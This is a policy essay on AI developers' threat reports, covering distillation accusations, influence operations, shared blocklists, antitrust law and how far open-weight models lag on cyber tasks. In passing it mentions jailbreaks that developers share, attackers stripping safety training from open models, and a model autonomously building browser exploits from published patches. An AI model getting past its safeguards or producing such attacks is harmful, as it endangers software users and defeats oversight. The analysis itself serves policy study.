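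The report quickly reached politicians. That month, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had called for urgent regulation that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun had no evidence that Anthropic had invented the campaign, and his employer had an interest in avoiding rules on open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest too, and ended the report by arguing that Claude's abilities were crucial for defence and that security teams should experiment with AI.

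Researchers have since treated the report as established fact. Woodward and Rogoyski use the campaign as one of two events to frame their argument about national access to frontier AI, even though they warn elsewhere that developers' announcements of danger may be partly marketing. They also cite independent analysts, who stressed that the attackers' tools were ordinary and that the novelty lay in how the AI coordinated them, but both points were already in Anthropic's account. A claim can therefore be cited many times while the evidence for it still comes from one company.

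### Accusations of distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request data that it traced to specific researchers |
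| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the 16 million exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 1%. We can therefore learn very little about DeepSeek from the total, though 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could still be useful for training.

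Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of the evidence. Anyone can look up a Moonshot employee's profile, but they can't see the request data that Anthropic matched it to. Anthropic also had to judge which requests to count for each accused company, because the companies bought access through resellers, at least one of which mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. It gave no margin of error for its counts.

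Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Anthropic claimed that their rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. That claim matters a great deal in the debate over export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic supports, because the controls look less effective if Chinese developers are catching up through their own ingenuity than if they are copying. Anthropic has data on one side of this question that its opponents can't examine.

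Anthropic made its next accusation in a June letter to US senators and White House officials. It told them that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for almost 29 million exchanges with Claude since April. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter and that Anthropic had never before named a major Chinese conglomerate in this way. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the dispute to Anthropic's plan to sell shares, since a frontier model is worth less if rivals can copy it. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want government help, though accusing Alibaba also meant telling investors that copying was a problem.

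The US response to alleged distillation by Chinese developers has mostly been threats. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, Washington accused the company of distillation and threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Zhou (2026) points out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for distillation.

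Congress has moved closer to Anthropic's position. In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic had used the phrase "capabilities extracted from American models" in February. The report's classified annex may contain other evidence, but the public can't check that either. The same month, Hansen (2026) cited Anthropic's post in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, which urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

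Anthropic could impose its own restrictions without Congress. In February it tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people had most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Zhou reports that in October it also stopped users from editing their conversation history with Claude in certain ways. Students and small companies that had nothing to do with distillation now face stricter rules because of findings they can't inspect.

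### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

Outsiders could check much more of OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts. One, which it called "Dark Clark", came from Russia and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The other, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran and placed almost 100 articles in small outlets under seven invented names.

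The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These internal reports are a remarkable source, but the people writing them wanted to impress their bosses. OpenAI compared their claims with public events and found that they had taken credit for things they hadn't done.

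Reporters could make similar comparisons. The Russians claimed to have tricked Peruvian schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian news story about one such event and a Polish article that led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake Iranian authors on the website Middle East Monitor.

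The Russian operation also ran a research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was the employees' own original research. Readers can find the articles, but they need OpenAI's evidence to learn who was paying for them.

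OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence campaigns spread, because a politician had responded in public. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI, so other researchers can apply it. Public sources confirm the school event, the article and the politician's reaction. The claim that Russians caused the event depends much more on the memos, whose writers OpenAI had caught exaggerating.

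OpenAI was careful about saying who directed the operations. It thought the Iranian accounts probably belonged to a company running a campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the company or its client. The Russian operators had claimed credit for work linked to Politology, a network with roots in the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether the same organization was behind both.

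*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes two outside investigations of Politology. Journalists working from leaked documents reported that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken it over, and researchers found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. Neither group needed a developer's logs, so outsiders can sometimes find evidence independently, although the invoices don't connect Politology to Dark Clark.

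OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities. The clearest public result was that Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages.

#### When the target is criticism of AI companies

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts, probably from China, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI had a more obvious interest in this subject because it depends on new data centres, which many Americans independently oppose for the same reason.

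OpenAI acknowledged that the debate over data centres was legitimate and objected to foreigners secretly manipulating it, which is a reasonable ground for banning them. Their involvement has no bearing on whether data centres raise electricity bills. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, the campaign achieved "basically nothing", so publicizing it may have done more to make real opponents look like dupes of China than the campaign did to win anyone over.

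### How this compares with commercial cyber intelligence

Private companies accused states of hacking long before AI developers did. In February 2013, the American security firm Mandiant published *APT1*, which attributed years of theft from at least 141 organizations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant kept most victims anonymous, as Anthropic later did, but it released more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other companies could search their own networks for these. Critics could also dispute Mandiant's reasoning, and some objected that it hadn't ruled out other culprits. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers.

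Mandiant made its evidence far easier to test than Anthropic did in 2025, partly because a malicious file can turn up on many victims' networks, while a conversation with Claude exists only on the servers that handled it. Anthropic also has to protect customers' privacy and avoid teaching attackers how it catches them. It shares technical indicators privately with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, so they can check parts of its work, but the public can't.

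In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared public reports by security firms with those of independent research centres. They found that the firms concentrated on sophisticated threats to prominent victims and neglected attacks on activists, human rights groups and others in civil society, who can't afford expensive protection. This bias is easy to miss when reading the reports one at a time. The researchers concluded that the firms' reports worked as advertising as well as intelligence, and that scholars and governments relying on them got a distorted picture.

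AI developers are likely to have a different bias. Since they learn about an operation from the attacker's account, they can see an attack on a poor activist as easily as one on a bank. But they miss attackers who use open-weight models or a competitor's service, and they choose which of their discoveries to announce. A developer would find it awkward to expose a large customer, or an agency of the government that regulates it. The reports still cover more than America's adversaries. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) named an Israeli commercial firm alongside operations from Russia, China and Iran.

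### Would the public know less without these reports?

Defenders of threat reports argue that without them people would not know about the misuse they describe, and they have good examples. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports, and OpenAI used these to piece together what it called a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). A security firm that works for corporate victims would have had little reason to look for this effort, and an intelligence agency might have found it and kept it secret.

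This is a convincing argument for publishing. If developers stopped, they would still have the logs and could still ban people and brief officials in private, as Anthropic did with its letter about Alibaba. They would have the same power, and outsiders would have even less chance to notice mistakes.

OpenAI's account of the Peruvian campaign deserves more confidence than Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 to the Chinese state, because reporters could confirm several steps of the campaign. Developers' threat reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. More bans could mean more attackers, better detection or a larger team of investigators. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned against reading too much into an early OpenAI report that found mostly ineffective campaigns.

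Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of attackers who used several companies' models, including a Russian group that wrote prompts in ChatGPT for use in other companies' video tools. Developers can see more by exchanging findings, as Anthropic did when it asked industry partners to corroborate some of its distillation claims. But if those partners start from the same tip, their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

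## Does sharing blocklists turn developers into a cartel?

A developer that finds an attacker can warn its competitors by describing the attack, so that they can defend against it, or by identifying the attacker, so that they can ban the same person. If developers shared a blocklist, one developer's mistaken ban could cut a user off from all of them. The developers would also look more like a cartel, a group of competitors who agree not to compete on something, in this case whom they serve.

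Public evidence shows that the largest American developers exchange attack patterns, and some exchange details that help find particular accounts. There is no public evidence of a shared list of people every developer must ban.

### What developers share

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks from frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

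- **Vulnerabilities** include jailbreaks and other ways of getting past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of a threat, so the agreement allows members to tell each other who they think is behind an attack. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including "threat actor profiling" for safety and security purposes. Banning users isn't on the list, but a developer with a profile of an attacker would presumably use it to find and close the attacker's accounts.

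It is harder to find out what members have exchanged. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but no names. It also reports that members have shared information in all three categories, so they may have exchanged names too. The Forum hasn't published the agreement, and outsiders can't tell whether a member that receives a name has to act on it.

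Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun to use the Forum to detect distillation. Detection probably requires details about accounts, because distillers spread their requests over thousands of them. Anthropic had already said in February that it shared technical indicators with other developers. Even if developers share no names, blocking an internet address or a payment card blocks everyone who uses it, which could include innocent customers of a reseller that also serves distillers.

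US authorities estimate that distillation also costs American developers billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The Forum's members may use the information they share only for safety and security. Stopping distillation can count as both, but it also protects the members' revenue.

Unlike a shared blocklist, the US government's AI clearinghouse collects reports of software flaws, checks them and coordinates the patches. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026) directed the Treasury to set it up with other agencies and companies that volunteered. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions users to ban. Gold Eagle also can't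 require a company to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

Gold Eagle could still favour insiders. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that the government hadn't said who would take part or how long participants would keep their findings to themselves. A company outside the program might learn of a flaw in its software weeks after its competitors did. Experts who spoke to Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected the program to help somewhat with deciding what to patch first.

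| What is shared | Example | What an innocent user could lose | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | A bug in a hospital's software | Nothing | Gold Eagle's stated purpose |
| Attack patterns | A prompt that defeats a safeguard | Answers to similar requests | The Forum reports it |
| Technical indicators | An internet address or payment card | Accounts with several developers | Anthropic reports it |
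| Identities | The name of a suspected attacker | Accounts with several developers | The Forum's agreement covers it, but no example is public |
| A binding blocklist | One ban that applies everywhere | Every account | None |

Sharing attack patterns affects individual users much less than sharing identities does, but it can still harm them. The Forum has used its members' information to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. If several developers adjust their classifiers to the same tests, a virologist whose question is refused by one model is more likely to be refused by the others.

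### How one mistake spreads

Suppose four developers each screen the same user. Each wrongly flags 1% of innocent users and catches 30% of attackers, and their errors are independent. These rates are illustrative.

If each developer acts only on its own flags, an innocent user loses all four services only if all four make a mistake:

*0.01⁴ = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million*

If one flag bans the user everywhere, the user keeps access only if all four developers get it right. The chance of losing everything is then:

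*1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%*

For an attacker, the chance of keeping at least one service when developers act separately is:

*1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99.2%*

Under sharing, the attacker has to escape all four:

*0.7⁴ ≈ 24%*

Separate bans barely work against an attacker who is prepared to try several models, because the attacker needs only one good one. In these results, sharing blocklists cuts the attacker's chance of keeping access by about three quarters, which is why developers want to share them.

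It does this but also harms many innocent users, because they far outnumber attackers. The table below assumes a million innocent users and 1,000 attackers. It also includes a compromise in which a user loses access to every service only after two developers independently flag them.

| Rule | Innocent users who lose all four services | Attackers who lose all four services |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts alone | Almost certainly none | About 8 |
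| One flag bans everywhere | About 39,400 | About 760 |
| Two flags ban everywhere | About 590 | About 350 |

If one developer's flag were enough to ban someone everywhere, about 98% of the people banned would be innocent. Requiring flags from two developers would stop fewer than half as many attackers, but it would shut out over 98% fewer innocent people. The two-flag rule works only if the second developer examines the user independently, because if it simply trusts the first developer's tip, one flag is again enough for a ban.

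Even without sharing, about 3.9% of innocent users would get at least one flag, but nearly all of them would lose one service and keep the other three. In the earlier example of a firm with two possible suppliers, a shared blocklist would let either developer impose the full $3m loss on its own, even B, whose refusal alone had cost the firm nothing.

Real errors aren't independent, because developers look for similar signs of danger. If all four always flagged exactly the same people, 1% of innocent users and 30% of attackers would lose access to all four whether or not the developers shared their lists. Real errors fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap, so a shared blocklist would probably do less harm and less good than the example suggests.

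### Content cartels

Social media companies began to pool their decisions several years earlier. In 2017, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Its members share "hashes", digital fingerprints of images and videos that one of them has identified as terrorist material. Other members can compare new uploads with these fingerprints to find copies.

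The system is useful because people repost the same material on many sites. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, GIFCT's members shared fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions of the video. A small platform could hardly have found them all by itself.

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek warned that this kind of cooperation could let "unaccountable content cartels" decide what people may say online, in a way as troubling as a monopoly. People want several competing platforms partly so that no single company controls public debate. But if the platforms all remove the same posts, a speaker gains little from having a choice.

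Douek asked what could make cooperation between platforms acceptable. She didn't argue for ending it, but called for transparency and accountability. GIFCT was weak on both, because outsiders couldn't check its database for mistakes. This particularly worried human rights groups, since footage that documents a war crime can look much like propaganda for it.

A blocklist of AI users would be harder to check than GIFCT's database, even for the companies using it. When a platform finds a match in the database, it has the video and can judge for itself. A developer that receives a name doesn't have the conversations that led to the accusation, which are on another company's servers. It can either trust the accuser or watch the user for evidence of its own.

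The penalty is also larger, because a banned user loses the whole service, whereas a platform that removes a video can leave the uploader's account open. Appeals would be difficult too. If three developers banned someone on a fourth's advice, that person would need to find out which company made the accusation, and by then the records might be gone under Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models. Sharing jailbreaks raises few of these problems, because a developer can test a jailbreak on its own model.

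Douek also expected cooperation to spread, which she called "content cartel creep" in a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) highlighted. The Frontier Model Forum's recent history gives her worry some support. In 2025 the Forum presented its agreement as narrow, meant for managing serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. About a year later, if Bloomberg's sources are right, three members were using the Forum against companies that copied their products.

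### When US law forbids joint exclusion

In the United States, a company acting alone can usually choose whom it deals with. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, is much stricter about competitors who agree to refuse the same customer or rival. Courts treat some of these group boycotts as illegal "per se", without weighing any benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", deciding whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

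#### *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941)

The Guild was an association of dress designers and textile makers who wanted to stop "style piracy", the sale of cheap copies of their designs. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent its members red cards naming uncooperative shops, and it fined members who sold to those shops. It also ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy.

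The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the Guild. It compared the scheme to an "extra-governmental agency" that made its own rules for commerce and punished people who broke them. The Guild argued that it was protecting its members from copying, but the Court held that this would not justify the boycott even if copying were unlawful.

The Guild's red cards were a shared blocklist used against copying, so they are the most worrying precedent for developers that cooperate against distillation. The important difference is that the Guild's members pressured shops to stop buying from other manufacturers, while a developer that bans a distiller is protecting its own service from someone who has broken its terms, often under a false identity.

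#### *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963)

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Texas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. The Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines without warning Silver, and refused to tell him why when he asked.

The Court said that in most industries this would plainly have been an illegal boycott. Stock exchanges were different because federal securities law required them to police their members, and that duty might sometimes justify a collective refusal to deal. But it couldn't justify one imposed without notice, reasons or a chance to reply. The Exchange therefore lost, and the Court didn't have to decide whether the Exchange's suspicions about Silver were correct.

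#### *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985)

About 100 office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest ran a cooperative that bought goods in bulk. The cooperative expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from it as a non-member, but lost its share of the profits.

The Court rejected Pacific's argument based on *Silver*. It explained that the Exchange had needed fair procedures because it claimed protection from the antitrust laws under another statute. The cooperative claimed no such protection, so its failure to hold a hearing didn't by itself make the expulsion illegal. The Court also narrowed the per se rule. A cooperative's expulsion of a member would normally fall under the rule of reason unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something businesses needed to compete.

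#### How the cases apply to developers

Sharing information carries less antitrust risk for developers than agreeing on what to do with it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about contractors who cheated them and customers who paid late. Each company still decided for itself whom to supply. By analogy, Anthropic can probably tell OpenAI that a group of accounts is fraudulent, and OpenAI can probably ban them if it decides to independently.

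A binding blocklist would be much riskier. The Forum's members supply many of the best models, so a court might well find that together they control something other businesses need. A security company that depends on frontier models could show this more easily than a rival developer that can train its own. The members could more easily defend a list of only proven attackers than one that included competitors.

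However, antitrust law protects competition and offers little to an individual whom developers wrongly exclude. If four developers ban an innocent student, the market for AI models works much as it did before, so the student would probably lose an antitrust case. After *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the student also couldn't win just by showing that the developers held no hearing. Antitrust law therefore does more to deter a cartel against rivals than to prevent the 3.9% error in the example.

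### The exemption for cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets competitors exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law. An indicator is information that helps identify an attack, such as the address of a server that sends malicious software. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, companies must first remove personal details that aren't directly related to the threat. An attacker's email address could therefore stay in if the attacker used it in the attack.

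The exemption does not cover a joint ban. Under another section of the same U.S. law, nothing in the law permits "boycotting" or the exchange of "customer lists". The law allows two developers to tell each other about an attacker's server, but it doesn't protect them if they agree not to serve a particular company.

Much of what AI developers worry about may also fall outside the exemption. The law covers threats to information systems and the data on them, so it may not cover someone asking a model how to grow a dangerous virus. It also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. Distillation through ordinary consumer accounts could therefore be excluded, though the law might cover it if it involved fraud or stolen login details.

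A person who suspects that a developer has passed their details to the government will find it hard to check, because the U.S. Code requires federal agencies to withhold shared indicators from anyone who makes a public records request. Agencies also generally can't use the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, which encourages companies to share but makes the exchange less useful for public oversight. The law gives companies outside an exchange no right to the information, so a small developer can't use it to demand the jailbreaks that the Forum's members have collected.

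The exemption may soon lapse. The law originally expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with gaps in between. The current renewal ends on December 11, 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that 35 business groups wanted a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill contained one, but the Senate version didn't.

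Both parties support a long renewal of the information-sharing law, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to add a ban on government attempts to restrict speech on social media. It also notes that a change in committee leadership could alter the law's prospects in 2027, but the current extension runs out before then.

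A lapse might change less than the business groups fear. In 2014, before the law existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange such information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" during the year of short renewals, though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

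Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI developers need to share, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly. That would make it safer for developers to exchange evidence about companies that copy their models. The amended law still wouldn't allow developers to agree to shut those companies out, as long as Congress kept the language on boycotts.

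## Do open-weight models limit the gatekeepers' power?

Even a blocklist that every developer shares can't stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Moonshot can close an account on its website, but it can't switch off a copy of Kimi that someone has already downloaded. Some critics conclude that safety gatekeeping achieves little, because nobody can control access to something that anyone can download.

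Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this view in June. He read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that nobody could now keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users, and he agreed. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that attackers can strip the safety training from an open model and retrain it for attacks. Restricting closed models would then mostly deprive defenders of them.

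Some attackers evidently find closed models useful enough to risk getting caught, although Saxe expects attackers to avoid these models because dedicated teams watch for misuse. The group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 used Claude Code in 2025, and developers keep catching others.

The better an open-weight model is, the more it limits the gatekeepers' power, because users refused by every closed developer lose less if they can switch to it.

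### How far behind are they?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag. For each open model, it finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

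The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made just after a release understates the usual lag.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines results from several security tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this measure. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on this comparison. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. A single test can give a very different impression. For example, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's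 new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 roughly matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months old. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

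*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models had a longer lag on private tests than on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo (the best US open model), December 2026 | 177 days |
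| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

These figures probably understate how far ahead the closed developers are. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Project Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview two months before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic's staff had it even earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also notes that one widely used index scored Fable 5 with its safeguard fallbacks in place, so the score reflects what the public gets rather than what the model can do.

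Uren's claim was therefore too strong when he made it. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models.

### Can open models find what Mythos found?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE tested whether small, cheap models could find the same flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested spotted Anthropic's flagship example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. People have cited this as proof that open models can do what Mythos does, although at least one of the eight, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is closed.

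The test was also much easier than the task Mythos had completed. AISLE gave each model the one function that contained the flaw, told it that the function handled data from the network, and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. Mythos first had to find the function in a large codebase. Fort acknowledges this, and argues that a good automated system would narrow down the code before calling the model.

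In a second test, AISLE gave the models the repaired function, which was safe. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, correctly called it safe in all three tries. Three others called it vulnerable every time. A model that always reports a flaw would have passed the first test perfectly, so the eight-out-of-eight result shows very little about those three. False alarms also take up human time, which open-source maintainers are already short of.

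GPT-OSS-120b fully worked out a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, from a single prompt, while a model that had passed the FreeBSD test called the code robust. None of the models reproduced the hardest part of Mythos' FreeBSD attack, splitting a program too big for the available space across 15 separate requests. Some suggested other ways around the limit, but AISLE did not test them.

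Later tests gave models more code to search. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran two open-weight models over about 50 FreeBSD files. Both at first appeared to miss the flaw, but clearbluejar qualified that result after a re-run. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* points out that a model that needs ten attempts can still be worth using at a tenth of the price.

AISLE sells a security system that works with many different models, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Its results do show that a skilled team without access to Mythos could have done useful work in April, but not that an unskilled team could have pointed an open model at its own software and received the same list of flaws.

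### Why can a short lag still matter?

Waiting a few months for an equally capable open-weight model matters much more to a company trying to fix its software before attackers reach it than to one that wants help with emails. Suppose, for illustration, that a new closed model can reveal flaws in an organization's software, that finding and patching them takes 120 days, and that attackers get an equally capable open-weight model after 90 days.

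An organization with access from the first day finishes patching on day 120, so it is exposed for 30 days. One that has to wait for the open model starts on day 90 and finishes on day 210, so it is exposed for 120 days.

| When the organization gets a capable model | When it finishes patching | How long it is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, through a trusted access program | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Day 60, when the developer widens access | Day 180 | 90 days |
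| Day 90, when the open model comes out | Day 210 | 120 days |

In this example, early access spares the favoured organization 90 days of exposure, the same length as the lag. If the lag fell to 10 days, the favoured organization would be exposed for 110 days and the excluded one for 120, so the developer's choice between them would hardly matter. If the lag rose to six months, the favoured organization would not be exposed at all, while the excluded one would still be exposed for 120 days. Open-weight models therefore reduce the gatekeepers' power, but at the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured in cybersecurity, most or all of the advantage of early access remains.

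The example assumes that attackers can do nothing until the open model arrives, and that patching ends on a particular day. In practice, some flaws stay unpatched for much longer, as Anthropic's reports to open-source projects have shown.

Publishing a patch can endanger users who don't have it yet, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 did this with six recent versions of Firefox. It used fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build webpages that could copy files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human input. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

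This is better evidence than AISLE's test of what open models can do, because the model produced working attacks. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and the model didn't have to discover the flaws, since the fixes pointed to them. Even so, software companies that take weeks to deliver a finished patch now have much less time than they used to.

### Will the gap close?

In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on a popular index and found that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on December 3, the date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. He didn't take the prediction very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. His doubts were justified, since Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on December 3.

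Other evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in cybersecurity for open models released between January and September 2025. But studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the general lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

There is also a theoretical argument that the gap should shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer whose spending grows every year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. They measure each model by its loss, meaning how badly it predicts text. More computation reduces the loss, with diminishing returns:

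*loss = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155*

Here *C* is the amount of computation, and 1.7 is the floor however large *C* gets. Better chips and algorithms help both developers, giving the meek one about 3.9 times as much effective computation each year. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective computation grows 14-fold.

With these numbers, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 19% a year for the meek developer and 34% for the leader. The gap between them widens for a little over three years, then narrows because the leader is so close to the floor that it has little left to gain. By year ten, the gap is less than half its peak.

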